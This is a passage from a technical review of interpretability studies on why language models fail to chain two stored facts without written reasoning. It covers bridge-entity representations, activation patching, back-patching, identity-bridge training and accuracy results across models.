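In another attempt, Balesni and colleagues rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity in layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes it. One version rewarded vectors that the logit lens decodes as the entity's name. The other rewarded vectors similar to the name's input embedding, the vector with which a token enters the network. Neither improved two-hop accuracy. In the second version, what the model learned did not carry over to the test questions, where the similarity stayed close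 to chance. That version therefore cannot show whether a bridge in the format of an input embedding would have helped.

Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions without written steps when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. It also did so without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with the facts of ten unrelated chains. Neither result shows that a model can look up a stored fact using a bridge entity it has resolved internally. As Balesni and colleagues note, training on both facts in one document can teach the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". When the facts are in the prompt, the model can read them through attention without retrieving anything from its MLP layers.

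### What changes when the model already knows the second fact

The most informative experiment combined a first-hop fact that was new to the model with a second-hop fact it already knew. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked it who created her favourite language. To answer, the model had to use what it had learned about Scala in pretraining. The researchers built 17 sets of about 20 such facts, covering 63 types of question.

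The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. Some of these answers were probably guesses. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the benchmark with 18 sets of facts. Llama 3 8B scored 8% before learning the new facts and 17% afterwards, while Qwen 2.5 7B rose only from 9% to 11%.

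Even a modest success counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that learning the bridge as an output always produces a vector unfit for further lookup. Fine-tuning taught the links from Nadia to Scala and from Russ to Hay in much the same way, both with the bridge as an output, so under that hypothesis the model should have failed on both.

The difference may come from the bridge entity. Scala appears many times in pretraining data, both as a word to predict and as a subject from which to predict other words, so the two formats may overlap. Hay, as a person, appears in only two facts. If so, the mismatch is not inherent in transformers, and enough varied training can reduce it. Pretraining may also have stored the facts about Scala in more layers than fine-tuning uses, including some that run after the first hop. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Balesni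 and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Putting one vector in the other's place

A more direct approach is to supply the bridge in a chosen format and test whether the model can use it. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) did an early version of this with GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large in *Memory Injections*. When the prompt was an unfinished sentence about where the world's biggest coral reef system lies, they summed the output vectors for the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef", scaled the result, and added it to the output of one attention layer.

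At the best layer and strength, this raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 45% in the small model and 68% in the large one on 106 handwritten prompts. On 1,000 automatically generated prompts, the gains were 424% and 204%, respectively. Injecting random common words changed the probability by between −17% and +18%. The gains on the generated prompts are less impressive than they sound, because the correct answers started with an average probability of 0.2% or less.

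The gains don't clearly count against the hypothesis, even though the injected vector was in the output format. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to take in tokens and to score them at the end, so its input and output formats are unusually close. The injection may also have raised the answer's score without any lookup. In one example, injecting "Thor" into "The God of Thunder is the son of" raised the probability of "Odin" from 0.84% to 3.37%, which could happen just because the two names are associated. Random words are a weak control for this, and the name of a different god would be a better one.

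In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) moved a bridge that the model had computed itself. One of their prompts for Vicuna 13B was "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They replaced the vector at "of" with the one at "Script", where the model may have resolved the company to Microsoft, so that the phrase "The current CEO of" ended in the resolved company. They also blocked attention between this phrase and the one describing the company. On 46 questions for which the model could recall both facts, accuracy was 50%, compared with 19.57% in a normal run and 35.71% with a prompt to think step by step.

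The comparison favours the intervention, because a question counted as correct if any combination of source and target layers worked, while the normal run had a single attempt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also accepted an answer anywhere in the next 20 tokens, so the model could have written "Microsoft" first and then looked up its CEO from the written name. Even where it did not, moving a vector to a lower layer gives it more layers of processing, and this extra depth could explain a success. The experiment suggests that a model can sometimes use its own bridge in place of a name, but it is a small proof of concept.

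Shi's later tests are larger and better controlled. They mostly work in the opposite direction, putting the vector of a written name where the internal bridge would be. For example, Shi took the vector at "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and substituted it into a two-hop question, at the end of the phrase that describes the country. The table compares the original question with the best single-layer replacement and with a question that names the entity.

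| Model | Description only | Vector of the written name inserted | Entity named in the question | Layers where insertion worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 |

All the figures are low because Shi did not filter out questions whose second fact the model did not know. The inserted vector recovered about 60% to 90% of the accuracy achieved by naming the entity. The rest of the network can therefore use a vector from an ordinary mention of the entity when that vector is placed at the end of a description.

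Shi then applied the same replacement to 213 questions after teaching the models new first-hop facts, such as a person's new citizenship. In models taught by ordinary fine-tuning or one of several related methods, the replacement raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance at that position would have helped.

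### Which format does the second hop need?

Shi also compared formats by training the bridge towards different targets. While fine-tuning a model on a new fact, this method adds a penalty for the distance between two vectors:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and e is the target. Both come from the same layer (layer 24 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B). When e was the unedited model's vector for the written name in the neutral sentence, accuracy on the 213 questions was 71% in Qwen 2.5 7B, 62% in Llama 3 8B and 63% in Qwen3 8B, compared with 30% in all three after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was only 22% to 23% when e was the name's output vector, and 25% to 27% when e was its input embedding.

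The contrast between output and input formats is therefore too simple. The raw input embedding worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the successful target was the vector of a written name after many layers of processing. A vector can also evidently support both writing an entity's name and looking up facts about the entity. Shi also used a vector from a prompt that leads the model to repeat the entity's name, and this gave 67%, 50% and 49%.

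On the Nadia and Scala benchmark, the same training raised accuracy to 49% in Llama 3 8B and 41% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The models scored 67% and 66%, respectively, when the question named the real entity. The two training rewards that Balesni and colleagues had tried gave at most 22% accuracy.

These gains are hard to interpret, partly because a processed vector contains more than the entity's identity. By the middle layers, the vector at a written "Japan" has gone through much of its enrichment and may already hold attributes such as "Tokyo" and "yen". Inserting it, or training the bridge to resemble it, could help by supplying attributes that the internal bridge forms too late to acquire. In that case, the gains would show that attribute extraction works much the same on a description as on a name, but not that the model's own bridge can go through enrichment.

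The failures in Shi's experiments also differ somewhat from those Balesni and colleagues imagined. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the vector at the end of the description was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions after ordinary fine-tuning, up from 23% before. So in many cases the description still referred to the old country, even though the model gave the new one when asked directly. These failures seem to come more from a first hop that fine-tuning had not fully changed than from a correct bridge in the wrong format.

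The problem is milder for facts learned in pretraining. Shi retrained Qwen 2.5 7B on first-hop facts it already knew, using the vector of the written name as the target. Accuracy on new two-hop questions whose separate facts the model knew rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The model's original bridges were evidently usable most of the time but could be made more reliable.

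Edits to second-hop facts provide less favourable evidence. Shi tested AlphaEdit, which changes early MLP layers using a key made from the named subject. After an edit to the second-hop fact alone, the models gave the new two-hop answer only 6% to 12% of the time, so the internal bridge rarely triggered the key. The bridge may have had the wrong format or appeared after the edited layers. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers did far better on questions that ended in a newly taught fact, at 81% to 89%. But it also damaged 58% to 74% of the other facts the models had known about the same relation, so part of its success may be a general push towards the new answer.

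### Swapping bridges between questions

Small transformers trained from scratch allow a stricter test, because researchers control every fact the model sees. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with two-hop questions, and moved the presumed bridge vector from one question into another. For example, if the vector from "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" represents Lennon, inserting it into a question about the birthplace of another song's performer should produce Lennon's birthplace.

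These swaps worked mainly in the middle layers at the first relation's position. They almost never worked early in training, when the model had memorised its training questions but could not answer new ones. Yet at that stage the logit lens already identified the bridge in 92.1% of cases for facts that also appeared in two-hop training questions. The model may have encoded the bridge without being able to use it, as the format hypothesis predicts.

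The same gap appeared later in training. The model could now answer new combinations of facts that it had practised in two-hop questions, but it still failed when it had seen the first fact only on its own. When Ye and colleagues inserted the bridge vector from those isolated facts into another question and let the model finish processing it, the model named the bridge 98.6% of the time. The logit lens alone identified the bridge in 81.3% of cases, compared with 98.8% for practised facts, so the bridge was harder to read from isolated facts by that measure.

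As training went on, vectors for the same bridge entity came to point in similar directions regardless of which fact produced them, and accuracy on new questions rose with this similarity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the same pattern for swaps between different facts with the same answer.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed the single facts behind the two-hop training questions, but kept other single facts with the same possible answers. The model at first correctly answered questions about some of the removed facts, which means its bridge vectors could also be read as answers. It then lost this ability while its two-hop accuracy kept rising, so a model can use a bridge without being able to name it.

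All of these swaps exchange one internal bridge for another. They show that a model can form a reusable representation of an entity, but the model might still use a different representation when the entity's name is written in the prompt.

### Training an entity to map to itself

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested whether the internal bridge can replace the name in a GPT-2-style model trained from scratch. They ran the first-hop prompt, took the vector from which the model predicts the bridge entity, and inserted it at the position of the entity's name in the second-hop prompt. This failed completely for chains the model had never seen as two-hop questions.

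Their remedy is to add training examples whose input and correct output are the same entity, such as "John Lennon" followed by "John Lennon". They call this an identity bridge. Without such examples, nothing in the data links Lennon as an answer to Lennon as a subject, so the model could treat the two as unrelated symbols and still learn each individual fact perfectly.

Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified one-layer model, in which each input token contributes a fixed score to each possible output. The relations mainly select the type of answer, so the entity's own scores must pick out the right one. In the running example, the scores that matter are these:

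| Input token | Score for "John Lennon" | Score for "Yoko Ono" |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine | High, from the first-hop fact | Not trained directly |
| John Lennon | High only if the identity example is present | High, from the second-hop fact |

Gradient descent tends to favour score tables with a simple, shared structure. Lin and colleagues formalise this by analysing solutions that minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. With the identity example, three of the four cells are high, and the simplest way to fill the fourth is to make it high too, so that both rows follow the same pattern. Without the identity example, two cells are empty, and matching "Imagine" to Ono is no simpler than matching it to anyone else's spouse. For the simplest version of the task and a large number of entities, they prove that the two-hop answer scores highest with identity examples but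 not without them. *Feature Resemblance (2026)* also includes a proof that identity examples are necessary in a stylised setting.

In a deeper network, the same pressure should align the two formats. The identity example trains the network to output "Lennon" from the vector of a written "Lennon", just as it does from the vector produced by "the performer of Imagine". If the network uses shared features for both, the two vectors become more alike, and what it has learned to do with the written name can carry over to the inferred one.

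In experiments with several transformer designs, accuracy on unseen two-hop questions was almost perfect with one first-hop relation and fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine. When Lin and colleagues kept correct identity examples for only some entities, accuracy closely followed the proportion of entities with correct examples.

However, the one-layer solution is a shortcut. It maps "Imagine" directly to a high score for "Yoko Ono", so the model does not perform a second lookup at inference. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard GPT-2 models also tend to solve the task this way. They found more signs of real alignment when they started training from smaller weights or penalised large weights more strongly. The vectors for the first-hop prompt then moved closer to those for the written bridge entity, and accuracy stayed higher when there were many relations.

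Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models on real single facts and tested them on prompts that left out the first relation, such as asking in which city a novel "was born". For two-hop questions that the models answered correctly after this training, the probability of the author's birthplace had also risen on the shortened prompt. They take this as evidence of a direct link from novel to city. But a novel has no birthplace, so a model might interpret the prompt as being about the author, which would still involve the bridge.

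Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides something like an identity bridge, because language models learn to repeat words. This could help explain why models combined a new fact about Nadia with old knowledge about Scala. But the models that learned about Russ and Hay could also write "Hay" and continue correctly from the written name, yet they failed when they had to take the same step internally. Being able to repeat a name is not enough for the internal bridge to stand in for the written name.

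## What is lost when the second lookup starts late, at the final position?

Even if the model's internal representation of the bridge entity worked as well as the written name, layers that had already run could not use it. A model that identifies John Lennon in a late layer has fewer layers left to find his spouse. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues propose that this is why models often fail two-hop questions even though they know both facts.

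### When the bridge and the answer become readable

Biran and colleagues hypothesized that a model uses one knowledge-extraction module twice, once for each hop. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and had 70,000 to 74,000 left for each model after removing shortcuts. From these they drew one set in which the model answered both the two-hop question and its first hop correctly, and another in which it answered each hop correctly on its own but failed the two-hop question. They also capped the number of questions for each type of bridge entity, which left 172 to 656 questions per set.

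They then used Patchscopes to find the lowest layer at which they could read the bridge or the answer. The table gives the average layer for correct answers, followed by the average for failures.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge at source position | Bridge at final position | Answer at final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 15.3 / 16.4 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 18.2 / 17.9 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
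| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 14.3 / 15.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 35.2 / 34.5 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.4 / 9.2 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 12.2 / 12.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

When the models answered correctly, the bridge became readable at the source position in roughly the first third of the network, and the answer became readable at the final position about four to nine layers later. This order fits a sequence of two lookups.

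The evidence that failures come from a late first hop is mixed. Biran and colleagues report that the bridge generally appears later when the model fails. At the source position, this holds for four of the six models, but the delay is only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B and reaches two layers or more only in the two Llama 3 models. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appears slightly earlier in failures.

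In three of the four Llama models, when the model answered correctly, the answer also became readable at the final position earlier, on average, than the bridge did. If the final position had to receive Lennon's identity before it could look up Ono, the bridge should become readable first. Perhaps the second hop often happens at "Imagine", and the final position receives the result. But the two averages cover different sets of questions, because in these three models Patchscopes found the bridge at the final position in only 34% to 46% of correct cases.

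To find out when information leaves the source position, Biran and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to it in seven neighbouring layers at a time, and also searched for signs of the bridge at the final position. In five of the six models, information seemed to arrive earlier in failures. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the average was layer 8.1 for failures and 12.8 for correct answers. They suggest that a model may pass information on before it has fully resolved the first hop. However, the blocking test counted an effect on correct answers only if the answer became wrong, while for failures it counted any change in the generated text. The looser criterion would tend to pick up effects in lower layers, so this difference may be weak evidence about the model.

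### Counting the layers that remain

The stages of single-fact recall give an estimate of how much processing a late start loses. For Llama 2 7B, Yu and colleagues place the first two stages in about layers 7 to 20, a span of 14 layers. A bridge that is readable at the source position by layer 9 has 11 of those layers left (10 to 20), while one that reaches the final position by layer 15 has only 5 (16 to 20). In both cases, the upper layers, which carry out the rest of the recall, still remain.

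By this count, a second hop loses few of the enrichment layers if it runs at the source position, but almost two thirds of them if it starts only after the bridge reaches the final position. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from different methods, applied to different questions with the relations in opposite orders. A vector may also become useful to an MLP layer before or after Patchscopes can read it.

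The same count suggests that a typical failure in Llama 2 7B doesn't start its second hop much later than a typical success. In failures, the bridge appears at the source position at layer 9.1 on average, which still leaves 11 layers, and at the final position at layer 16.4, which leaves 4, compared with 5 in successes. These averages could hide large delays in some questions, and losing a single layer could matter if that layer held the fact.

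### Sending a later vector back

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation more directly with back-patching, which puts a vector from a later layer into an earlier one so that the layers in between can process it again. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", an experimenter could record the vector at "is" after layer 20, then run the prompt again and substitute it at the same position after layer 5. The layers from 6 upwards would then process a vector that may already represent Lennon. The experimenter doesn't have to supply the bridge entity or change the model's weights.

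They tried copying from a later layer to an earlier one at the source position and, separately, at the final position. They counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers led to the correct answer. The table gives the number of possible pairs, which is L(L − 1)/2 for a model with L layers.

| Model | Possible pairs of layers | Failures repaired, source position | Failures repaired, final position |
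|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

Back-patching could repair between 32% and 66% of failures, so at a minimum the models already contained what they needed to produce those answers. Biran and colleagues go further and take the result as strong support for the view that later layers sometimes lack knowledge that earlier layers hold.

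This inference is less secure, because hundreds of tries give a lucky result many chances. Suppose that each of the 496 pairs in Llama 2 7B had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer simply by disturbing the computation. The chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 39%

which is close to the observed 41%. Real tries are far from independent, since vectors from neighbouring layers are similar, so the true contribution of luck could be much smaller. The number of pairs also fails to predict the results. Pythia 6.9B has the highest repair rate with 496 pairs, and Llama 2 13B the lowest with 780. Still, a disturbance would not need to be very lucky if the right answer was already a close second.

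The experiment has no control to measure how much luck contributed. A control could insert vectors from unrelated questions, using all the same pairs of layers, or choose the best pair on half of the questions and test only that pair on the rest. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but this doesn't show that back-patching is usually harmless, because a question passes if just one pair leaves the answer intact, and copying a vector back by a single layer may hardly change anything. They acknowledge that only some back-patches work, and they present the figures as a measure of potential.

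At the final position in Llama 2 13B, repairs mostly moved vectors from upper layers into low ones, as expected if the second hop needed the lower layers. But a vector inserted lower down also goes through more layers, so the repair could work because of the extra processing rather than the facts those layers store. At the source position, most repairs used vectors from fairly low layers. Biran and colleagues think these repairs gave the model a better chance at the first hop. If so, they provide little evidence about the second.

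Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching differently. In their account, placing a vector from a deep layer into a low layer makes the model more likely to recall the final answer early, so the bridge does not have to go through a missed lookup.

A more specific test would rerun the network with the MLP layers switched off between where the vector is inserted and where it was taken from. If this removed the benefit while the model could still answer the first hop, the lower MLP layers would be the likely source of the second fact. If the benefit remained, the extra attention steps would be a better explanation.

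### When the bridge outscores the answer

A model can also fail by answering with the bridge. Yu and colleagues studied this in Llama 2 7B with prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the first entity, the bridge and the answer are all people. For this prompt, they compared Leopold, the correct answer; Maria, Mozart's mother and the bridge; and Constanze, Mozart's own spouse. Across 568 such prompts, the correct answer ranked highest in 52.3%, the bridge in 42.4% and the first entity's own relation in 5.3%. The comparison covered only three names per prompt, so it doesn't show how often the model would have written something else.

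The vector at "mother" is the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is". In the shorter prompt, the upper layers at "mother" help produce "Maria" as an answer. They therefore perform the same computation in the longer prompt, where "Maria" is the wrong answer.

Using activation patching, Yu and colleagues found that the final prediction depended more on those upper layers when the model failed by favouring the bridge. The share of importance at the first relation's position, here "mother", was as follows.

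| Model | Correct answer favoured | Bridge favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.66% | 5.43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.98% | 18.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.23% | 21.52% |

Their logit-flow method gave the same contrast in all three models. So getting information about the bridge to the end of the prompt isn't enough. In these failures in Llama 2 7B, the information arrived around layer 28, so it could activate only the answer-producing parameters in layers 28 to 31. Those are 4 of the 12 layers that normally combine an entity's features with a relation, and the information arrived too late to use any of the earlier enrichment layers. It raised the score of the correct answer, but it raised the score of the bridge even more.

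For example, suppose Leopold has a score of 10 and Maria a score of 9 before layer 28. If the information from "mother" then adds 1 to Leopold and 3 to Maria, Leopold ends with 11 and Maria with 12. The model now gives the wrong answer, Maria, even though the second lookup raised the score of the right one.

This account partly agrees with Biran and colleagues, since an earlier arrival would give the second lookup more layers. But the bridge's effect also depends on when it arrives. Zhang and colleagues found that in the middle layers of GPT-J, the bridge's name at the final position seemed to help the correct answer. Near the top of the network, few layers remain that could use the same name as an input, and it is already close to the form the model outputs.

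The word order probably makes this problem worse. In ordinary text, her name could easily follow "Mozart's mother", so preparing "Maria" at that position would help the model predict the next word. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", the word after "Imagine" is much less likely to be "John". The 42.4% figure may therefore overstate how often the bridge wins in questions worded like the running example.

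Correct two-hop answers are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found that the relation positions mattered less in these answers than in single-fact questions, which suggests that the final position drew mostly on Mozart's features. Those features already include Leopold, because he is Mozart's father. A model could therefore treat "mother's spouse" as "father" and skip Maria. The usual shortcut tests would miss this, since "Mozart's spouse is" leads to Constanze rather than Leopold. Some of the contrast in the table may come from comparing correct answers that bypassed the bridge with failures that went through it.

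### Back attention

Yu and colleagues' remedy, back attention, lets lower layers read vectors from higher layers at other positions, which ordinary attention cannot do. In their example, a lower layer at the end of the prompt could read what the upper layers had computed at "mother". The representation of Maria would then be available early enough to be enriched and later combined with "spouse".

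Yu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with back attention from scratch on an arithmetic task. It performed about as well as a two-layer transformer and much better than an ordinary one-layer model, which shows that back attention can make up for missing depth. They also added back attention to four pretrained models, and accuracy rose on five reasoning datasets.

The results for pretrained models are less clear evidence of reuse. Back attention adds new weights, which the model has to learn to use during fine-tuning. An improvement could come from vectors that now pass through the original fact-storing layers, or from what the new weights learned about the task. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned on the same data, with as many new weights but no access to higher layers, would help separate these explanations. Showing that the second hop uses facts stored in the lower layers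 would still require disabling those facts.

### Three kinds of loss

A late second lookup can go wrong in at least three ways, which call for different remedies.

| Loss | What happens after the bridge appears | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The remaining layers do not store the link from Lennon to Ono | Storing the link there, or sending the bridge back to layers that hold it |
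| Too few steps | The remaining layers store the link, but the network ends before they finish using it | Running those layers again |
| Interference | The model finds Ono, but Lennon has a higher score | Lowering Lennon's score just before the output |

Back-patching a vector from layer 20 to layer 5 gives it access to more stored facts and more steps, and may also change how strongly the bridge entity competes at the end, so the result does not distinguish between these effects. Restricting the rerun to layers above the usual enrichment range would be more revealing, because it would add steps without giving access to the facts stored in lower layers.

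The deep-layer edits by Zhang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that missing knowledge is the problem. The small transformer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* is a clearer example, because its upper layers had not learned to look up facts that appeared in training only as single facts. A mismatch between the bridge and the stored key would produce much the same behavior, since the model would store the fact but fail to retrieve it.

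Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues could decode the correct answer from the vector at the final position in 33% to 65% of the failures they studied, depending on the model. This suggests that many failures are not simply due to missing knowledge. If the vector already contained the answer, the model had found it but then output something else. But Patchscopes runs more layers on the vector, so it might sometimes complete a lookup that the model had left unfinished, which would suggest that the model had too few layers left.

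Liu and colleagues examined questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B got wrong despite knowing every fact, and found signs of more than one problem. In low layers, the final answer was harder to read than for questions the models got right, which Liu and colleagues interpret as weak early recall. In deeper layers at the final position, the answer often had no clear advantage over the bridge entities. The first pattern is consistent with missing or inaccessible knowledge and the second with interference. Both problems could occur in the same question, because the bridge entity can more easily outweigh a weakly recalled answer.

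### Accuracy by bridge type

The differences between kinds of bridge are very large. If only the number of remaining layers mattered, the kind of bridge would matter only insofar as models resolve some kinds earlier than others. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues counted the question types with strong evidence for each hop, meaning a positive result in more than 80% of cases. For the first hop, the number rose from 18 of 52 in Llama 2 7B to 25 in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B. For the second hop, it fell from 10 to 7 and then to 5.

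These numbers measure internal signs of each hop, not correct answers. Sohee Yang and colleagues measured accuracy in a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), which took more care to exclude shortcuts. The best models could combine facts they knew in over 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only about 6% when it was a year, as in the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Larger models did only slightly better, but models did far better when they could write out their reasoning.

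It is unclear why years are so difficult. Countries are the subject of many sentences, so a model has many chances to learn facts that start from a country. Years also appear often, but usually as details about something else. The upper layers may therefore store more facts about countries, or the internal vectors for countries may match the stored keys better. A year could also emerge in a later layer than a country. The accuracy figures alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

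### Accuracy in newer models

Newer models have improved, even though model size had only a weak effect in 2024. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Many of the bridges are numbers, as in the difficult questions about years. The templates allow many possible answers, so guessing the most common one succeeds less than 5% of the time. Some runs added a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

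| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, an older model, reached 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions in its best setting. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Claude Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. The Gemini results are somewhat less certain because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt discouraged reasoning with the prompt and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the service hid some. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

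The scores also depended on the type of fact. When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A model may know a fact well enough to answer a direct question but not to use it in a chain.

Open models still lose much of their accuracy when they combine facts from memory. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. They used only chains whose individual facts each model knew, and removed chains in which Wikidata directly links entities that are not neighbours. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. *Omanic* (2026) similarly reports only about 60% accuracy on multi-hop questions under direct prompting, even when the model answered every component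 question correctly.

These figures can't be compared precisely across generations because the data sets differ. On Liu and colleagues' questions, Llama 3 8B failed 41% of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, and GPT-J failed 56%. An older model can look better than a newer one if its test contains more shortcuts or easier bridges. But within Greenblatt's data set, the improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro is too large to dismiss. The results don't show whether it comes from more layers, more copies of each fact or better internal bridges.

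### Is the problem depth or memory?

Putting the facts in the prompt separates the number of steps from access to stored facts. Detkov and colleagues did this with invented names, so that the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly, so they had enough layers for two or three successive lookups when attention could read each fact from the text.

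This makes a general shortage of steps less likely to be the main reason for their two-hop failures from memory. It could still be the main reason, because reading a fact from the prompt may take fewer layers than enriching an entity and extracting an attribute. Attention can also find "Lennon" in the prompt at any layer that has a suitable head, while a stored fact is available only in the layers that hold it.

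In less capable models, chaining itself can fail even when the prompt supplies the facts and none have to be recalled. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a list of links in a random network, the models could name a point's direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. The two-link task requires a model to follow many branches and exclude points that are also direct neighbours. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an even simpler test, which gives three people's birth years and names three others born in the same years as them. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

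Greenblatt's questions about sums come closer to isolating how much a late lookup from memory hurts performance. In one, the model must add two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. In a harder version, it must add two numbers and name the element with that atomic number. The element's name is a simple fact, but the model can look it up only after finding and adding both numbers.

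| Model | Gives the sum | Gives the element whose atomic number is the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

The harder set excludes atomic numbers from the facts to be added, but this probably explains little of the drop, because the models did about equally well on sums with and without them. Both models could usually produce the sum but often failed to use it to start another lookup. One would expect this if the sum became available too late, or if the model could output the sum but it did not match the key for the element.

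The effect of filler tokens is harder to explain by layer order alone. Filler raised Opus 4's two-hop accuracy from 17% to 31%, and repeating the question had a similar effect. Each extra token adds a position with the same stack of layers, so the model can do more computation in parallel but has no more layers to use in sequence. It must therefore have already had enough layers to answer many of the questions it got wrong without filler.

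The extra positions may help the model resolve the first hop in lower layers, leaving more of the network for the second. They could also let it gather more evidence for the answer, helping the answer compete with the bridge. Part of the benefit may be unrelated to either hop. On the sums, repeating the question helped Opus 4.5 most when the prompt had no solved examples, raising its accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7%. Greenblatt suggests that repetition can substitute for examples, so some failures may come from how the model handles the task format.

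## Does training store second-hop facts again in later layers?

If a model identifies John Lennon only halfway through its layers, the remaining layers may need their own copy of the fact that links him to Yoko Ono. To test whether training creates such copies, researchers have mainly used small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts, because they can control how often each fact appears in training and in what role.

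### The circuit behind the idea

The explanation comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They generated a random network of facts in which each entity is the subject of 20 facts, and trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model on it. The training data included every fact on its own, plus two-hop questions that combined only facts from a fixed 95% of the total. Those facts can be called practised, and the other 5% isolated.

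With 2,000 entities, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them, a delayed improvement known as grokking. When both facts were isolated, however, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, even though the model could recall each fact. Larger models learned in fewer steps but still failed when both facts were isolated.

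Wang and colleagues then traced the computation with the logit lens and activation patching. The questions had the order "Imagine, performer, spouse". By layer 5, the vector at "performer" represented Lennon, while the vector at "spouse" still represented only the relation. The upper layers combined the two to produce "Yoko Ono". The bridge, here Lennon, was already readable at layer 5 when the model was still memorising, but replacing its vector then barely affected the answer. The vector's influence grew as the model began to generalise, so the long training apparently added the second lookup in the upper layers.

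They explain this change by how much the model has to store. With 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop training questions, a model that memorises everything has to store 313,600 items, whereas one that looks facts up twice needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, the model generalised sooner when weight decay was stronger or there were more two-hop questions per fact.

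The same account explains why the model fails on isolated facts. No training question required the upper layers to supply these facts, so nothing in training pushed the model to store them there. In these failures, layer 5 still held the right bridge entity and relation.

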